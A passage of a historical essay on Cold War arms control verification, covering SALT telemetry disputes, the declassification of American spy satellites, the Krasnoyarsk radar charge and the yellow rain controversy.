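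The only size limit the Soviets had accepted was that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper and 15 per cent wider increases its volume by about 52 per cent, and the SS-19 was about 45 per cent larger than the missile it replaced. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that the talks had allowed 15 per cent in only one dimension, or in some combination of the two. The State Department nevertheless concluded that the SS-19 was not a violation, and said it had complained to show how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered. The two governments later defined that distinction in the draft of the next treaty, SALT II, using a missile's launch weight and its throw-weight, which is roughly the weight it can send towards its targets.

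### Whether privacy hid cheating

Critics thought the commission made cheating too comfortable. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says that several assumptions about arms control had "proved false", including the expectation that complaints to the commission would get a satisfactory response. It points to later Soviet conduct, including the SS-25 missile and the building of missile-tracking radars, the best known of which became the one at Krasnoyarsk.

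The Carter administration also had a conflict of interest, because it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, and a finding that the Soviets had broken SALT I would have made that harder. The public could not check the administration's verdicts on Soviet compliance against the commission's records. In January 1978 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, arguing that keeping the negotiations completely private was "pointless and counterproductive" when so much about them was already public. The committee accepted that officials should still delete material for genuine security reasons.

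The late dismantling is the best evidence for raising violations in private. The Soviets admitted a failure, accepted a penalty of sorts and completed the dismantling without the Americans publishing any photographs. A public accusation might have made it harder for Moscow to concede, although there is no way to tell from this episode. The dispute did not stay private. Within about two years the State Department had described it to the Senate, though without releasing the photographs.

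The Heritage Foundation drew the opposite lesson from the same case, taking the leftover discrepancies as a sign that the Soviets would seek small advantages whenever American attention slackened. It also complained that they had 64 modern missile submarines at sea when the agreement allowed 62. The administration answered that the extra boats did not yet count because they had not had their sea trials.

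The dispute was partly about how much cheating an agreement could tolerate. A defence of the second treaty in the CIA's *SALT II* starts from the premise that the United States needed verification because it did not trust the Soviets, but warns against judging verification by whether it could catch the slightest violation. The State Department likewise conceded that some cheating might go undetected, but said that it would discover anything large enough to change the nuclear balance early enough to respond. *The politics of verification*, from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats "adequacy" as an essentially political judgement on which people with different interests will disagree. Better photographs would not have settled whether the delay in dismantling 41 launchers was a lapse or a warning sign.

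The complaints described in 1978 seem to give little support to the charge that the commission hid serious cheating. The United States accepted the Soviet account of the silos, the Soviets corrected the delay, and the SS-19 broke only a rule that the Soviets had never agreed to. The commission's weakness was that it depended on the accuser being able to explain its complaint. Explaining a complaint about silos gave away little, because Moscow already knew that satellites were photographing them, but explaining one about radio signals could give away far more.

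### What a missile's radio signals reveal

The new SALT II definition of a heavy missile depended on weights that a camera cannot measure. As early as 1969, Captain John Meceda of the NRO had noticed that American planners wanted to limit throw-weight without saying how they would verify it. The best evidence of these weights was telemetry, which the Americans intercepted from ground stations around the Soviet Union, from ships and aircraft, and from satellites such as Rhyolite, first launched in June 1970.

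Soviet engineers needed telemetry because a test missile does not come back in one piece. Instruments on board measure such things as acceleration, fuel flow, tank pressure and steering, and a radio sends each measurement to the ground on its own channel. A foreign listener who records the signal must first work out which channel carries which measurement. Once he has found the accelerometer, he can estimate the missile's mass, because the instrument registers the engine's push divided by the mass it is pushing:

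mass = thrust / accelerometer reading

In an invented example, the final stage of a missile pushes with a force of 10,000 newtons and its accelerometer reads 5 metres per second squared, so the stage and its cargo have a mass of 2,000 kg. A moment later the reading jumps to 5.56 while the thrust stays the same. The mass has fallen to about 1,800 kg, so the stage has released a warhead of about 200 kg. Further jumps would reveal further warheads. The listener can estimate the thrust from how fast the engine burns fuel and the speed of its exhaust. If he cannot, he can still work out from the two readings that the warhead made up about a tenth of the original mass.

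Telemetry can also reveal a missile's unused capability. The Soviet SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile, and the talks were about intercontinental ones. The Heritage Foundation reported that American analysts had decoded telemetry from SS-20 tests and concluded that the missile was carrying about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it could have reached intercontinental range, but photographs of its exterior would not have shown the difference.

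Encryption makes these measurements unreadable to anyone without the key. Critics charged that the Soviets had broken the Interim Agreement's ban on concealment by encrypting the SS-20's telemetry. That was hard to prove because the agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, and said little about missile performance. A paper in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office pointed out that the bans on concealment and interference protected a declining share of the factors affecting strategic stability. The State Department's report on the SS-20 noted that the Soviets were deploying it to replace older medium- and intermediate-range missiles.

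Suppose a missile sends fifty channels of telemetry and encrypts ten. If the United States complains about encryption in general, the Soviet Union can answer that nobody needs those ten channels to check compliance with the treaty. To rebut this, the Americans would have to say that they need, for instance, the fuel flow on channel 7. The Soviets would then know that the Americans had intercepted telemetry from that test and correctly identified the channel. They would also know that the Americans had no other good way to estimate the missile's weight and could manage without the other nine channels. Soviet engineers could agree to send channel 7 unencrypted on the next flight and rearrange the others.

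The commission's privacy did not help with this, because the Americans most needed to hide the information from the Soviet delegate. The critics' public complaint could also reveal secrets. If the Heritage Foundation was right about the ballast, any Soviet reader of its study would have learned that the Americans had broken the encryption and what they had found.

Announcing what would count as a violation could help the other side. In 1972 the United States declared which kinds of test would show that the Soviets were turning an anti-aircraft missile into a defence against ballistic missiles. Major General Lew Allen of the NRO said that this told Moscow what American intelligence would be looking for. He added that the Soviets could run such a programme without telemetry, and the Americans would have no grounds for protest because routine tests of anti-aircraft missiles often used none.

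### From a partial ban to handing over the tapes

SALT II, signed in June 1979, made telemetry more important because it limited the qualities of missiles as well as their numbers. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that these qualitative limits were largely why the treaty was a problem for the Carter administration. Breckinridge confirms in *Technical Collection* that the treaty's "technical means" included signals intelligence as well as overhead reconnaissance, so the ban on deliberate concealment could apply to a missile's radio signals.

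A common understanding attached to Article XV set out the compromise. Each side could transmit telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form, but neither could deliberately deny telemetry to the other when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This banned the encryption that mattered most to the Americans and let the Soviets keep the rest of their test data secret. But to prove that encryption impeded verification, the accuser would still have had to name the missing measurements.

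The United States never ratified SALT II, although both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits. The Soviet Union continued to encrypt its missile test data. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that this encryption violated Soviet commitments under the treaty, but a public charge gave Moscow no more reason to stop than a private one did.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed on 31 July 1991, removed the need to argue about which channels mattered. Article X required each side to broadcast all the telemetry from its flight tests of long-range missiles and, with limited exceptions, banned encryption, jamming and other ways of keeping it from the other side. After a test, the side that launched the missile also gave the other a recording of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret it.

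An American official could now base a complaint about a missile's weight on a recording that Moscow had supplied, without revealing what a listening post had picked up. The listening posts were still useful because analysts could compare their own recording with the official one to see whether anything was missing. The United States would have risked exposing the posts only if the two recordings disagreed and it decided to say so. The arrangement required each side to give its main rival detailed data on how its missiles performed, the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman think can make an agreement impossible. The two governments accepted this exposure in the last months of the Soviet Union, when each had less to fear from the other than in 1972.

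START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and required the United States and Russia to exchange much less telemetry. The new treaty did not limit throw-weight, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance. They agreed to share data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, mainly as a gesture of openness. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and that June the United States said it would stop providing telemetry from its launches. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the formal obligation to exchange the data.

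## Admitting that spy satellites exist, 1961 to 2011

American officials distinguished the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, meaning that the satellites existed, from "facts about" the satellites, such as how sharp their pictures were. The documents in Richelson (2007), *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, show one administration after another arguing over whether to make the satellites' existence public.

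### Kennedy's blackout

President Kennedy imposed the secrecy around spy satellites early in his term. After the U-2 shootdown of May 1960, he feared that the Soviet Union would try to interfere with satellites too, particularly if the United States openly admitted spying from space. A Soviet leader could more easily ignore a satellite that nobody had admitted to. Some of Kennedy's advisers disagreed, arguing that secrecy made it easier for opponents to portray the programme as illicit.

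Soviet leaders already knew what the satellites were for. In a 1960 intelligence estimate, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Probable Reactions to U.S. Reconnaissance Satellite Programs*, analysts assumed that Moscow knew how badly the United States wanted pictures of Soviet territory. According to President Eisenhower's memoirs, Khrushchev said at the Paris summit in May 1960 that any country was free to photograph the Soviet Union by satellite. A June 1980 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*, reproduced in the CIA's *Unsolicited Proposal to Assess* (1980), recounts the exchange but warns against reading much into it. The Soviet Union bitterly opposed American satellites until it had reliable ones of its own, and its attitude changed only in September 1963.

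The blackout was also fairly easy to see through. In the early 1960s the Pentagon had publicly named a satellite programme, Samos. Around December 1961 it stopped giving the name and mission of certain satellites at launch but kept describing all the others, so anyone could pick out the secret ones. In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told about 100 educators in Nashville that thanks to satellite reconnaissance he knew how many missiles the enemy had. The *New York Times* reported his remark two days later. The *Proceedings* article calls presidents the most notable leakers on the subject.

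### Laird against Kissinger, June 1972

The first serious attempt to end the secrecy came when the Nixon administration had to win Congress's support for the 1972 agreements. On 8 June, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommending that the government acknowledge satellite reconnaissance. Laird said it was already "widely known" and that admitting it would convince people that the United States could verify the agreements without inspectors.

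Laird had support from the CIA, the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to an undated memo, the National Reconnaissance Office at one point favoured release, but by 23 May 1972 its deputy director had drafted a paper for Laird recommending silence. Laird seems never to have received it.

That draft, Naka (1972), *Joint Paper on Disclosure*, presents both sides fairly. Disclosure would spare government spokesmen some awkwardness and might add "somewhat" to the credibility of verification. It might also encourage other countries to accept space reconnaissance as legitimate, and draw attention away from the other national technical means, presumably including the listening posts.

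Naka disagreed, arguing that people who doubted the agreements would continue to doubt them and would then ask what the satellites could and could not see. He worried about revealing the satellites' capabilities, and even more about revealing their limitations, which the Soviets could use to plan concealment. Newspapers were already giving the public the basic idea without official help, and an acknowledgement could never be withdrawn. He listed unpredictable reactions, including those of China, France and ordinary Soviet citizens, and was unsure how disclosure would affect NASA's own Earth observation programme. He would reconsider only if the agreements were in serious danger of failing in Congress.

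Kissinger sided with the sceptics within days of 9 June, when two of his aides summarised the arguments for him and advised against an announcement. His deputy, Alexander Haig, sent the decision to the agencies on 17 June. Staff at the National Reconnaissance Office called the reversal "unexpected but not unwelcomed". In the office's *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972), they guessed that he saw no real benefit for ratification and did not want to risk a bad reaction in Moscow or elsewhere.

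The decision was awkward because Nixon had already mentioned a satellite in his letter to Congress. Officials had cut the letter's passage about satellites, but the National Security Council staff restored an example later the same day, so the letter said that the ABM Treaty would prohibit interference with "a satellite in orbit used for verification". When the Joint Chiefs asked what this meant for the secrecy rules, the staff told them to treat the satellite as hypothetical. In *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements*, Helms (1972) quoted the sentence to the heads of the intelligence agencies and reminded them that nobody else could expand on it.

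The Senate approved the ABM Treaty that August by 88 votes to 2. Disclosure could have won few additional votes, which suggests that Kissinger was right about its benefit.

### Colby against Schlesinger, and a problem with discussing it at all

William Colby, the director of central intelligence, reopened the question in August 1974, less than two weeks after Gerald Ford succeeded Nixon. He asked Kissinger for presidential instructions and argued for declassification. He wrote that officials who answered questions about arms control in public had to break the security rules or look unresponsive. James Schlesinger, now secretary of defense, replied the next day that there was little to gain and much to lose. He had also opposed disclosure in 1972, from the White House budget office.

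Colby's support for release deserves some weight, because the law made the director of central intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods, which gave him as much professional reason as anyone to exaggerate the danger. But an interagency working group had recommended in January that the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance stay classified as Secret, and it did.

Two more studies had reached opposite conclusions by mid-1976. One proposed also admitting to the satellites that intercepted telemetry and other signals. Discussing what could safely be released meant telling more people the secret, and Lew Allen, by then director of the National Security Agency, objected that the paper would go to officials who weren't cleared to know that the United States intercepted communications from space.

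### The decision of September 1978

SALT II forced the Carter administration to decide whether to admit that the United States had spy satellites, because critics said the country could not catch the Soviet Union cheating on the treaty. Officials could answer only that they would rely on "national technical means", a phrase that meant nothing to much of the public and sounded evasive. In May 1978 Carter lowered the classification of the satellites' existence from Secret to Confidential, but this still kept it from the voters he needed to persuade.

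On 7 August Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, asked Carter to declassify it altogether. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, held their memo back until a committee could study the question. Warren Christopher, Vance's deputy, later said the intended audience was people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating".

The committee's issue paper, which accompanies Blake (1978), *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives*, set out the dangers of admitting that the satellites existed. Secrecy about the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance was the "first line of defense" for everything else about the satellites. Without it, reporters and citizens could use the Freedom of Information Act to demand details and pictures. Some agencies thought this pressure would be practically irresistible. Others thought the government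 could still withhold the details, as it did when it discussed nuclear weapons without saying where they were. Developing countries might call for controls on photography from space, and the Soviet Union might object even though it had similar satellites.

By then few agencies wanted to keep the secret for good, but they disagreed about when to admit it and whether the admission would achieve anything. John Blake, the CIA's deputy director for administration, called the admission "an empty shell which will not convert any Doubting Thomases" unless the government also released pictures to prove what the satellites could do. Confirming that the satellites existed would not show a voter who feared Soviet cheating whether they could spot a hidden missile.

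The State Department had at first favoured releasing photographs, but changed its mind and asked for more study. The photographs had several things against them:

- A picture reveals something about the camera. The issue paper considered this more acceptable for older satellites, which dropped film back to Earth, than for the newest ones.
- Other countries would see their own airfields and missile sites and realise how much the satellites showed about them.
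- The Soviet Union accepted satellites that checked treaties but treated photography for other purposes as espionage. It might use a wider release to justify its anti-satellite weapons.
- Side-by-side comparison would show up Soviet technology, which might provoke Moscow to take a harder line.

Blake wanted to use pictures to persuade the public but warned that they would also help the Soviet Union improve its concealment. A country that accuses another of a violation faces the same dilemma. The United States had no accusation to make yet, but it still had to decide how much to reveal to convince its own citizens that it could make one.

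The committee met on 20 September and recommended admitting only that the satellites existed. Carter agreed the next day and acknowledged the satellites on 1 October, in a speech about space at the Kennedy Space Center. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, had urged him not to draw attention to the change of policy. Officials prepared answers to 31 likely questions and allowed only one Pentagon office to give them. The State Department told Moscow and the allies a few days before the speech.

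### A manual sold for $3,000

A spy case had hastened the decision. William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, had sold the Soviet Union the manual for the KH-11, the newest American photographic satellite, for $3,000. His trial was due to start on 30 October 1978. To explain what he had betrayed, prosecutors might have to acknowledge in court that such satellites existed, and perhaps disclose how well they worked.

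The CIA director's staff considered the coming trial the only strong reason to act quickly. The Office of Performance Evaluation and Improvement's *Meeting of the SPRC on Declassification* (1978) says that if the admission came out at the trial, the government would lose some of the benefit of volunteering it. The staff wanted Carter to wait for a fuller study but to decide before the trial began. Turner worried that an announcement just before the trial might damage the prosecution, but the Justice Department did not share his concern.

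A jury convicted Kampiles in November. The judge allowed a censored copy of the manual into evidence but refused to release it to reporters. The *Proceedings* article complained that the court had kept from Americans what the Soviets already knew, but conceded that nobody could tell Americans without telling the rest of the world.

The damage from the sale is harder to establish. Wilson (1978), in *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, cited unnamed officials who said the Soviets had taken the KH-11 for a satellite without a camera. By their account, the Soviets had therefore left weapons in the open when it passed overhead, and apparently began to hide some after reading the manual. Moscow had known for years that the United States photographed it from space. If the officials were right, it hadn't known which satellite to hide from, and the case is good evidence for separating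 the "fact of" from "facts about". In August, however, intelligence sources had told the same newspaper that the Russians had long known this satellite was taking pictures. The *Proceedings* writer suspected that officials were planting a false story. Both accounts came from people with an interest in what the Soviets believed, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

### Were the fears wrong?

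The State Department reviewed the reaction two weeks after Carter's speech and found nothing alarming. The CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) relays the department's finding that congressional offices considered the news "a bit of a non-event". Vasev, a Soviet diplomat, called photographic satellites the "backbone" of verification for both sides but warned that third countries might be more sensitive. Robert Rosenberg of the National Security Council staff thought the result "very good" compared with what opponents had forecast.

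The review is weaker evidence about the longer term. Two weeks was too short for a campaign in the United Nations or a run of information requests to develop. Governments at the UN were still deciding what to say, and American diplomats expected an argument over a French plan for an international agency with its own monitoring satellites. The diplomats would now have to oppose the plan while admitting that the United States had such satellites. The advance warnings to other governments may also have softened the reaction.

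The 1978 admission provides almost no evidence about whether Kennedy should have acknowledged the satellites in 1961. At that time the Soviet Union had no reconnaissance satellites that the United States could interfere with in return, and it had not promised to leave American ones alone. By 1978 it had both the satellites and the treaty obligation.

Both of those were already in place in June 1972, so the calm of 1978 suggests that Laird could have had his way without much harm. It is doubtful that he would have gained much. State Department speakers found verification easier to explain after Carter's speech, but their audiences remained sceptical, as Blake had predicted. The review concluded that the government might have to disclose more than the "fact of" to overcome public cynicism, and a task force under Turner went on studying the release of photographs. The full Senate never voted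 on SALT II, so there was no vote count to show whether the admission had changed any minds.

### The releases after Carter

The 1978 debate also produced a prediction that one admission would lead irresistibly to others, but the next admission took almost nine years.

| Year | What the government released | Age at the time | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | The fact that satellites could send pictures almost at once ("near-real-time") | About ten years | Very little, since no pictures came with it |
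| 1992 | The existence of the NRO | 31 years | Whom to ask for records |
| 1995 | Pictures from CORONA, the first successful American photographic satellites | About 23 to 34 years | What the satellites had photographed |
| 1996 | The fact that satellites collected signals | At least 35 years | Very little, since no intercepts came with it |
| 2011 | The GAMBIT and HEXAGON photographic satellites | 48 and 40 years since their first flights | How the cameras worked |

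Attentive readers learned little from several of these admissions. The journalist Philip Klass had described plans for near-real-time imaging in a 1971 book, five years before the first KH-11 flew in December 1976. A Senate committee had mentioned the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in a 1976 report, but the NRO's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) reminded staff that Carter's speech would change nothing for them and that the office was "still not officially admissible".

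Signals satellites stayed secret longer partly because of other governments. When the NRO proposed admitting to them in 1995, State Department intelligence officials seem to have worried about the reaction in Australia, Britain and Germany, which hosted the ground stations. Hans Mark, who ran the NRO in 1978, had been willing to acknowledge photographic satellites but suggested tightening secrecy around signals satellites at the same time.

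The CORONA release was different because it included the evidence itself. President Clinton's order covered more than 800,000 pictures taken between 1960 and 1972. Historians could now use the pictures of Soviet missile fields to check claims such as the American assertion in 1968 that no new complexes had appeared. They could not check claims from the disputes that followed the 1972 agreements, because the last CORONA film came back in May 1972, the month that Nixon and Brezhnev signed them.

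GAMBIT and HEXAGON photographed the Soviet Union during those disputes. Outsiders had been guessing for decades about HEXAGON, which they nicknamed "Big Bird". The 1980 article reported that it carried radar and that ground staff could watch through its zoom lens as if they were on board. In fact, it sent its film back in capsules. The government corrected the record in September 2011, 25 years after the last HEXAGON launch and 32 years after the signing of SALT II. It still said little about the KH-11, the type of satellite that took the picture Trump tweeted in 2019.

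## The Krasnoyarsk radar and yellow rain: two accusations of the 1980s

On 23 January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report that accused the Soviet Union of breaking arms control agreements in seven ways. Congress had required the report by law. American officials had already raised all seven complaints with Moscow, in the Standing Consultative Commission or through diplomats. Reagan wrote that these private talks would continue, but the report made the charges public while the two governments were still arguing about them.

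The White House fact sheet archived with Reagan's message (Reagan Library, 1984) gives the rule and the finding for each charge but almost none of the evidence. The findings vary in certainty.

| Charge | Agreement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a biological weapons programme, and helping to make and use toxins and chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Biological Weapons Convention and 1925 Geneva Protocol | Violation |
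| Giving too little notice of a military exercise in September 1981 | Helsinki Final Act | Violation |
| Encrypting missile telemetry | SALT II | Violation |
| Building a radar near Krasnoyarsk | ABM Treaty | "Almost certainly" a violation |
| Testing a second new type of ICBM | SALT II | Probable violation |
| Deploying the SS-16 missile | SALT II | Probable violation |
| Testing nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Likely violation |

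The administration was more certain about the toxins than about the radar. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty, but by then most of the scientific evidence for the toxins had been discredited.

Publishing the charges also led people to expect the United States to act on them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the administration had done nothing, which led some people to demand countermeasures and others to doubt that new treaties were worth having. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, still thought the commission was the wrong place for such complaints because, he said, it was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and the problem was violations.

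### A radar 760 km from the border

A nationwide missile defence needs large radars, which take longer to build than its other parts. A radar in the wrong place may therefore be the first sign that a country is preparing a forbidden defence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explains. The ABM Treaty's negotiators still wanted each country to be able to watch for an attack, so Article VI allowed each country to build new early-warning radars, but only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". According to the introduction to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, this rule kept such radars from helping to defend the interior. Large radars that tracked objects in space or checked compliance with arms control agreements were exempt and could stand anywhere and face any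 direction.

In July 1983 American analysts spotted a large unfinished radar in satellite photographs of Abalakovo, in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. The press reported the discovery almost at once. Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating* cites a *New York Post* column of 27 July headlined "New Soviet Radar Violates SALT Pact".

The analysts' own findings stayed secret. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) places the radar about 760 km north of the nearest border. Its antennas pointed north-east across eastern Siberia, on a bearing of 40 degrees. In that position the radar would fill a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage.

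Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which would have made it legal. The interpreters had reason to doubt this because its antennas leaned back only 20 degrees, the same angle as on three other new radars they had identified as early-warning stations. An older Soviet radar with that tilt could follow objects from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. That range covers warheads approaching from a distance but not the sky overhead, where satellites pass. To track satellites, the Soviets had combined antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees.

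American officials often made the more alarming claim that the radar would direct interceptor missiles in a defence of Soviet Asia. The interpreters did not support this claim. They judged that the radar was for early warning, and noted that its tilt differed from that of the radars they thought would manage a missile battle around Moscow. Showing that the radar was for early warning was enough to prove a violation, because Article VI banned an early-warning radar in that place whatever else it could do.

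### Checking the charge without American photographs

To test the charge, an outsider had to know where the radar stood and which way it faced, and neither required a sharp picture. The receiver building was 95 metres long and, by the interpreters' estimate, would be 86 metres high, so even a camera that could only show objects of 10 metres or more would have picked it out. The Los Angeles Times reported that American satellites could resolve objects as small as four inches, about a hundredth of that size.

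In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite photograph of the site from Space Media Network, a Swedish company that sold such pictures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), the photograph appeared to confirm the American charge. Readers could now check the radar's position without seeing spy satellite images.

The CIA released a censored copy of the interpreters' report in 2011. The censors left in the radar's location, bearing and dimensions but seem to have cut the dates of individual photographs, which would help show how often the satellites covered the site. The details that proved the violation were therefore mostly not the ones the agency wanted to protect.

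Talking about the discovery did reveal one weakness in American intelligence: it had found the radar late. By comparing the radar with similar ones, the interpreters estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years before they saw it. The Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and long northern nights. The Heritage Foundation, which put the delay at about 18 months, thought that American intelligence had not known to look there. Either explanation would have interested Soviet officials with something else to hide, but neither would have helped them hide the radar, which was far too big to move or cover.

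### What the congressmen saw

In September 1987 Soviet officials let three Democratic congressmen visit the site with four aides and two scientists. The visitors, the first Westerners to see it from the ground, took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video in four hours, and brought home concrete samples. They concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty for the time being, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987).

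Their main reasons had little to do with Article VI. They found shoddy construction, no protection against a nuclear blast and at least two years of work still to do, so they thought the radar unlikely ever to direct a missile defence. But an early-warning radar can violate the treaty's limits on location whether or not it is protected against a blast. The unfinished work gave them a better legal argument. The treaty counts a missile-defence radar from the time construction begins, but Article VI only forbids a country to "deploy" an early-warning radar inland, and the Soviet Union had arguably not yet deployed this one.

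The State Department said the visit changed nothing and that the Soviets would have to dismantle the radar. Much as in the dispute over the SS-19 missile, the two sides could agree on what was at the site and still disagree about what the treaty prohibited.

Some Soviet officials had already accepted the American reading. In a note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI. He explained that the antenna faced inward to cover the north-east, from which missiles might come. Almost nine months later, the visitors were still told the space-tracking story.

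By then the two governments were arguing about what the Soviet Union would get for giving up the radar. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze offering to dismantle it if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for an agreed period. He also suggested using it jointly for peaceful purposes, and complained about an American radar in Greenland. The Americans refused to offer anything in return for ending a violation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission and the Soviets determined not to give one.

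The Soviets conceded in October 1989, when Shevardnadze said in a speech that building the radar "constituted an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The United States had refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the radar came down, and Shevardnadze was presenting his government as one that corrected its mistakes. He also said the admission gave Moscow the right to insist on an answer about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

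American evidence probably mattered less to this outcome than those political reasons, because Moscow had always known what it was building. But the evidence had made the space-tracking story hard to defend, and the United States had lost very little by using it.

### The evidence for yellow rain

Secretary of State Alexander Haig made the toxin charge in a speech in West Berlin on 13 September 1981. He said that samples from Southeast Asia contained high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. Six months later, *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (Haig, 1982) accused Lao and Vietnamese forces of using toxins under Soviet supervision, and Soviet troops in Afghanistan of using nerve gas and other chemicals.

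Most of the alleged victims were Hmong, a highland people in Laos whom the CIA had recruited in the 1960s to fight the communists. Many had fled to camps in Thailand. They described aircraft spraying a sticky yellow substance that fell like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and deaths. Haig drew on more than 200 interviews describing 261 attacks in Laos and at least 6,504 deaths. He also had the account of a Lao pilot who defected in 1979 and said he had fired chemical rockets.

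The physical evidence was much weaker. American laboratories had tested about 50 samples for known chemical weapons without finding any. A laboratory found high levels of trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins, in four samples, two from Laos and two from Cambodia. Only one of these results was available when Haig spoke in Berlin. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), researchers who had read declassified documents found that his only evidence was one unconfirmed analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Haig maintained that he had relied on far more than one sample.

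Some of the other evidence was secret. Haig cited "national technical means" and "sensitive information" that often pinpointed when and where an attack had taken place, but he did not describe either. He admitted that this secrecy was one reason people doubted him, and said that people had taken personal risks to get some of the information.

He wrote that information from all sources, including the secret evidence, gave direct and specific support for 28 of 124 reported attacks in Cambodia. For the others, he had signs that some kind of attack had happened, such as troop movements and air activity, but these would also accompany an attack with conventional weapons.

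The United States had tried to get an independent answer. It had complained privately to Laos from 1978 and to Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979. In December 1980 it persuaded the United Nations General Assembly to order an investigation, by 78 votes to 17 with 36 abstentions. But Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan would not let the investigators in, so the team interviewed refugees in Thailand instead. Its December 1981 report was inconclusive.

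### Pollen, then bees

*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) makes the most detailed case against the charge. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist, was not a neutral historian, since he did some of the research that undermined the charge. But he and Julian Perry Robinson rely heavily on American government telegrams and on results from government laboratories, several of which had no reason to help the Soviet Union.

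In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, looked at a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several other countries found the same. American officials publicly acknowledged the pollen that November, but said the Soviets had added commercially collected pollen so that the dried poison would lodge in people's lungs. Sharon Watson, the army analyst who had first suggested that the poison was a trichothecene, called it a "very clever mixture".

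Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found two problems with this theory. The pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on the same leaf. A factory in the Soviet Union would not have produced either result. Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the spots as bee faeces when he heard them described.

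Nobody knew whether Asian honeybees ever defecated together in numbers large enough for people to mistake the result for a spray. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched large numbers of bees leave their nests and fly almost out of sight. For several minutes yellow spots fell over an acre or more. The next month, a similar shower fell on an American government team. Further tests showed that the pollen grains in one sample were empty shells, as they are after a bee has digested the contents.

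A similar scare had occurred in 1976, when villagers in Jiangsu, in eastern China, saw yellow drops fall from the sky and some thought aircraft had sprayed poison. Scientists from Nanjing University traced the drops to bees and published their findings the next year, but Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

### Laboratories that could not repeat the result

Bee faeces could in principle have carried toxins, so the laboratory results still mattered. Almost all the positive results came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which reported trichothecenes in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims.

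| Laboratory | Samples tested | Samples with trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 from people | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |

The sharpest disagreement concerned a yellow sample from an alleged attack near Phu Bia, in Laos, on 13 March 1981. Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of T-2, one of the trichothecenes, its highest result for any sample. The American and British laboratories each tested a portion of the same material and found nothing, though they should have been able to detect a few parts per million.

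American military intelligence analysts replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. Meselson and Robinson answer that pure T-2 is stable, and suspect contamination. The Minnesota scientists had worked for years with much larger quantities of the same toxins, and a trace left on the glassware could have spoiled a test meant to detect a few parts per million or billion.

In experiments on monkeys, army scientists found that testing blood for the breakdown product of T-2 was useful for detecting poisoning only in the first six hours. Most refugees from Laos had walked for weeks before anyone took their blood. The laboratory had also reported toxins in 24 of 146 control subjects (about 16 per cent). The rate among alleged victims was higher, but Meselson and Robinson could not find adequate records of how the laboratory had run the controls, so the difference may mean little.

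### The doubts were secret too

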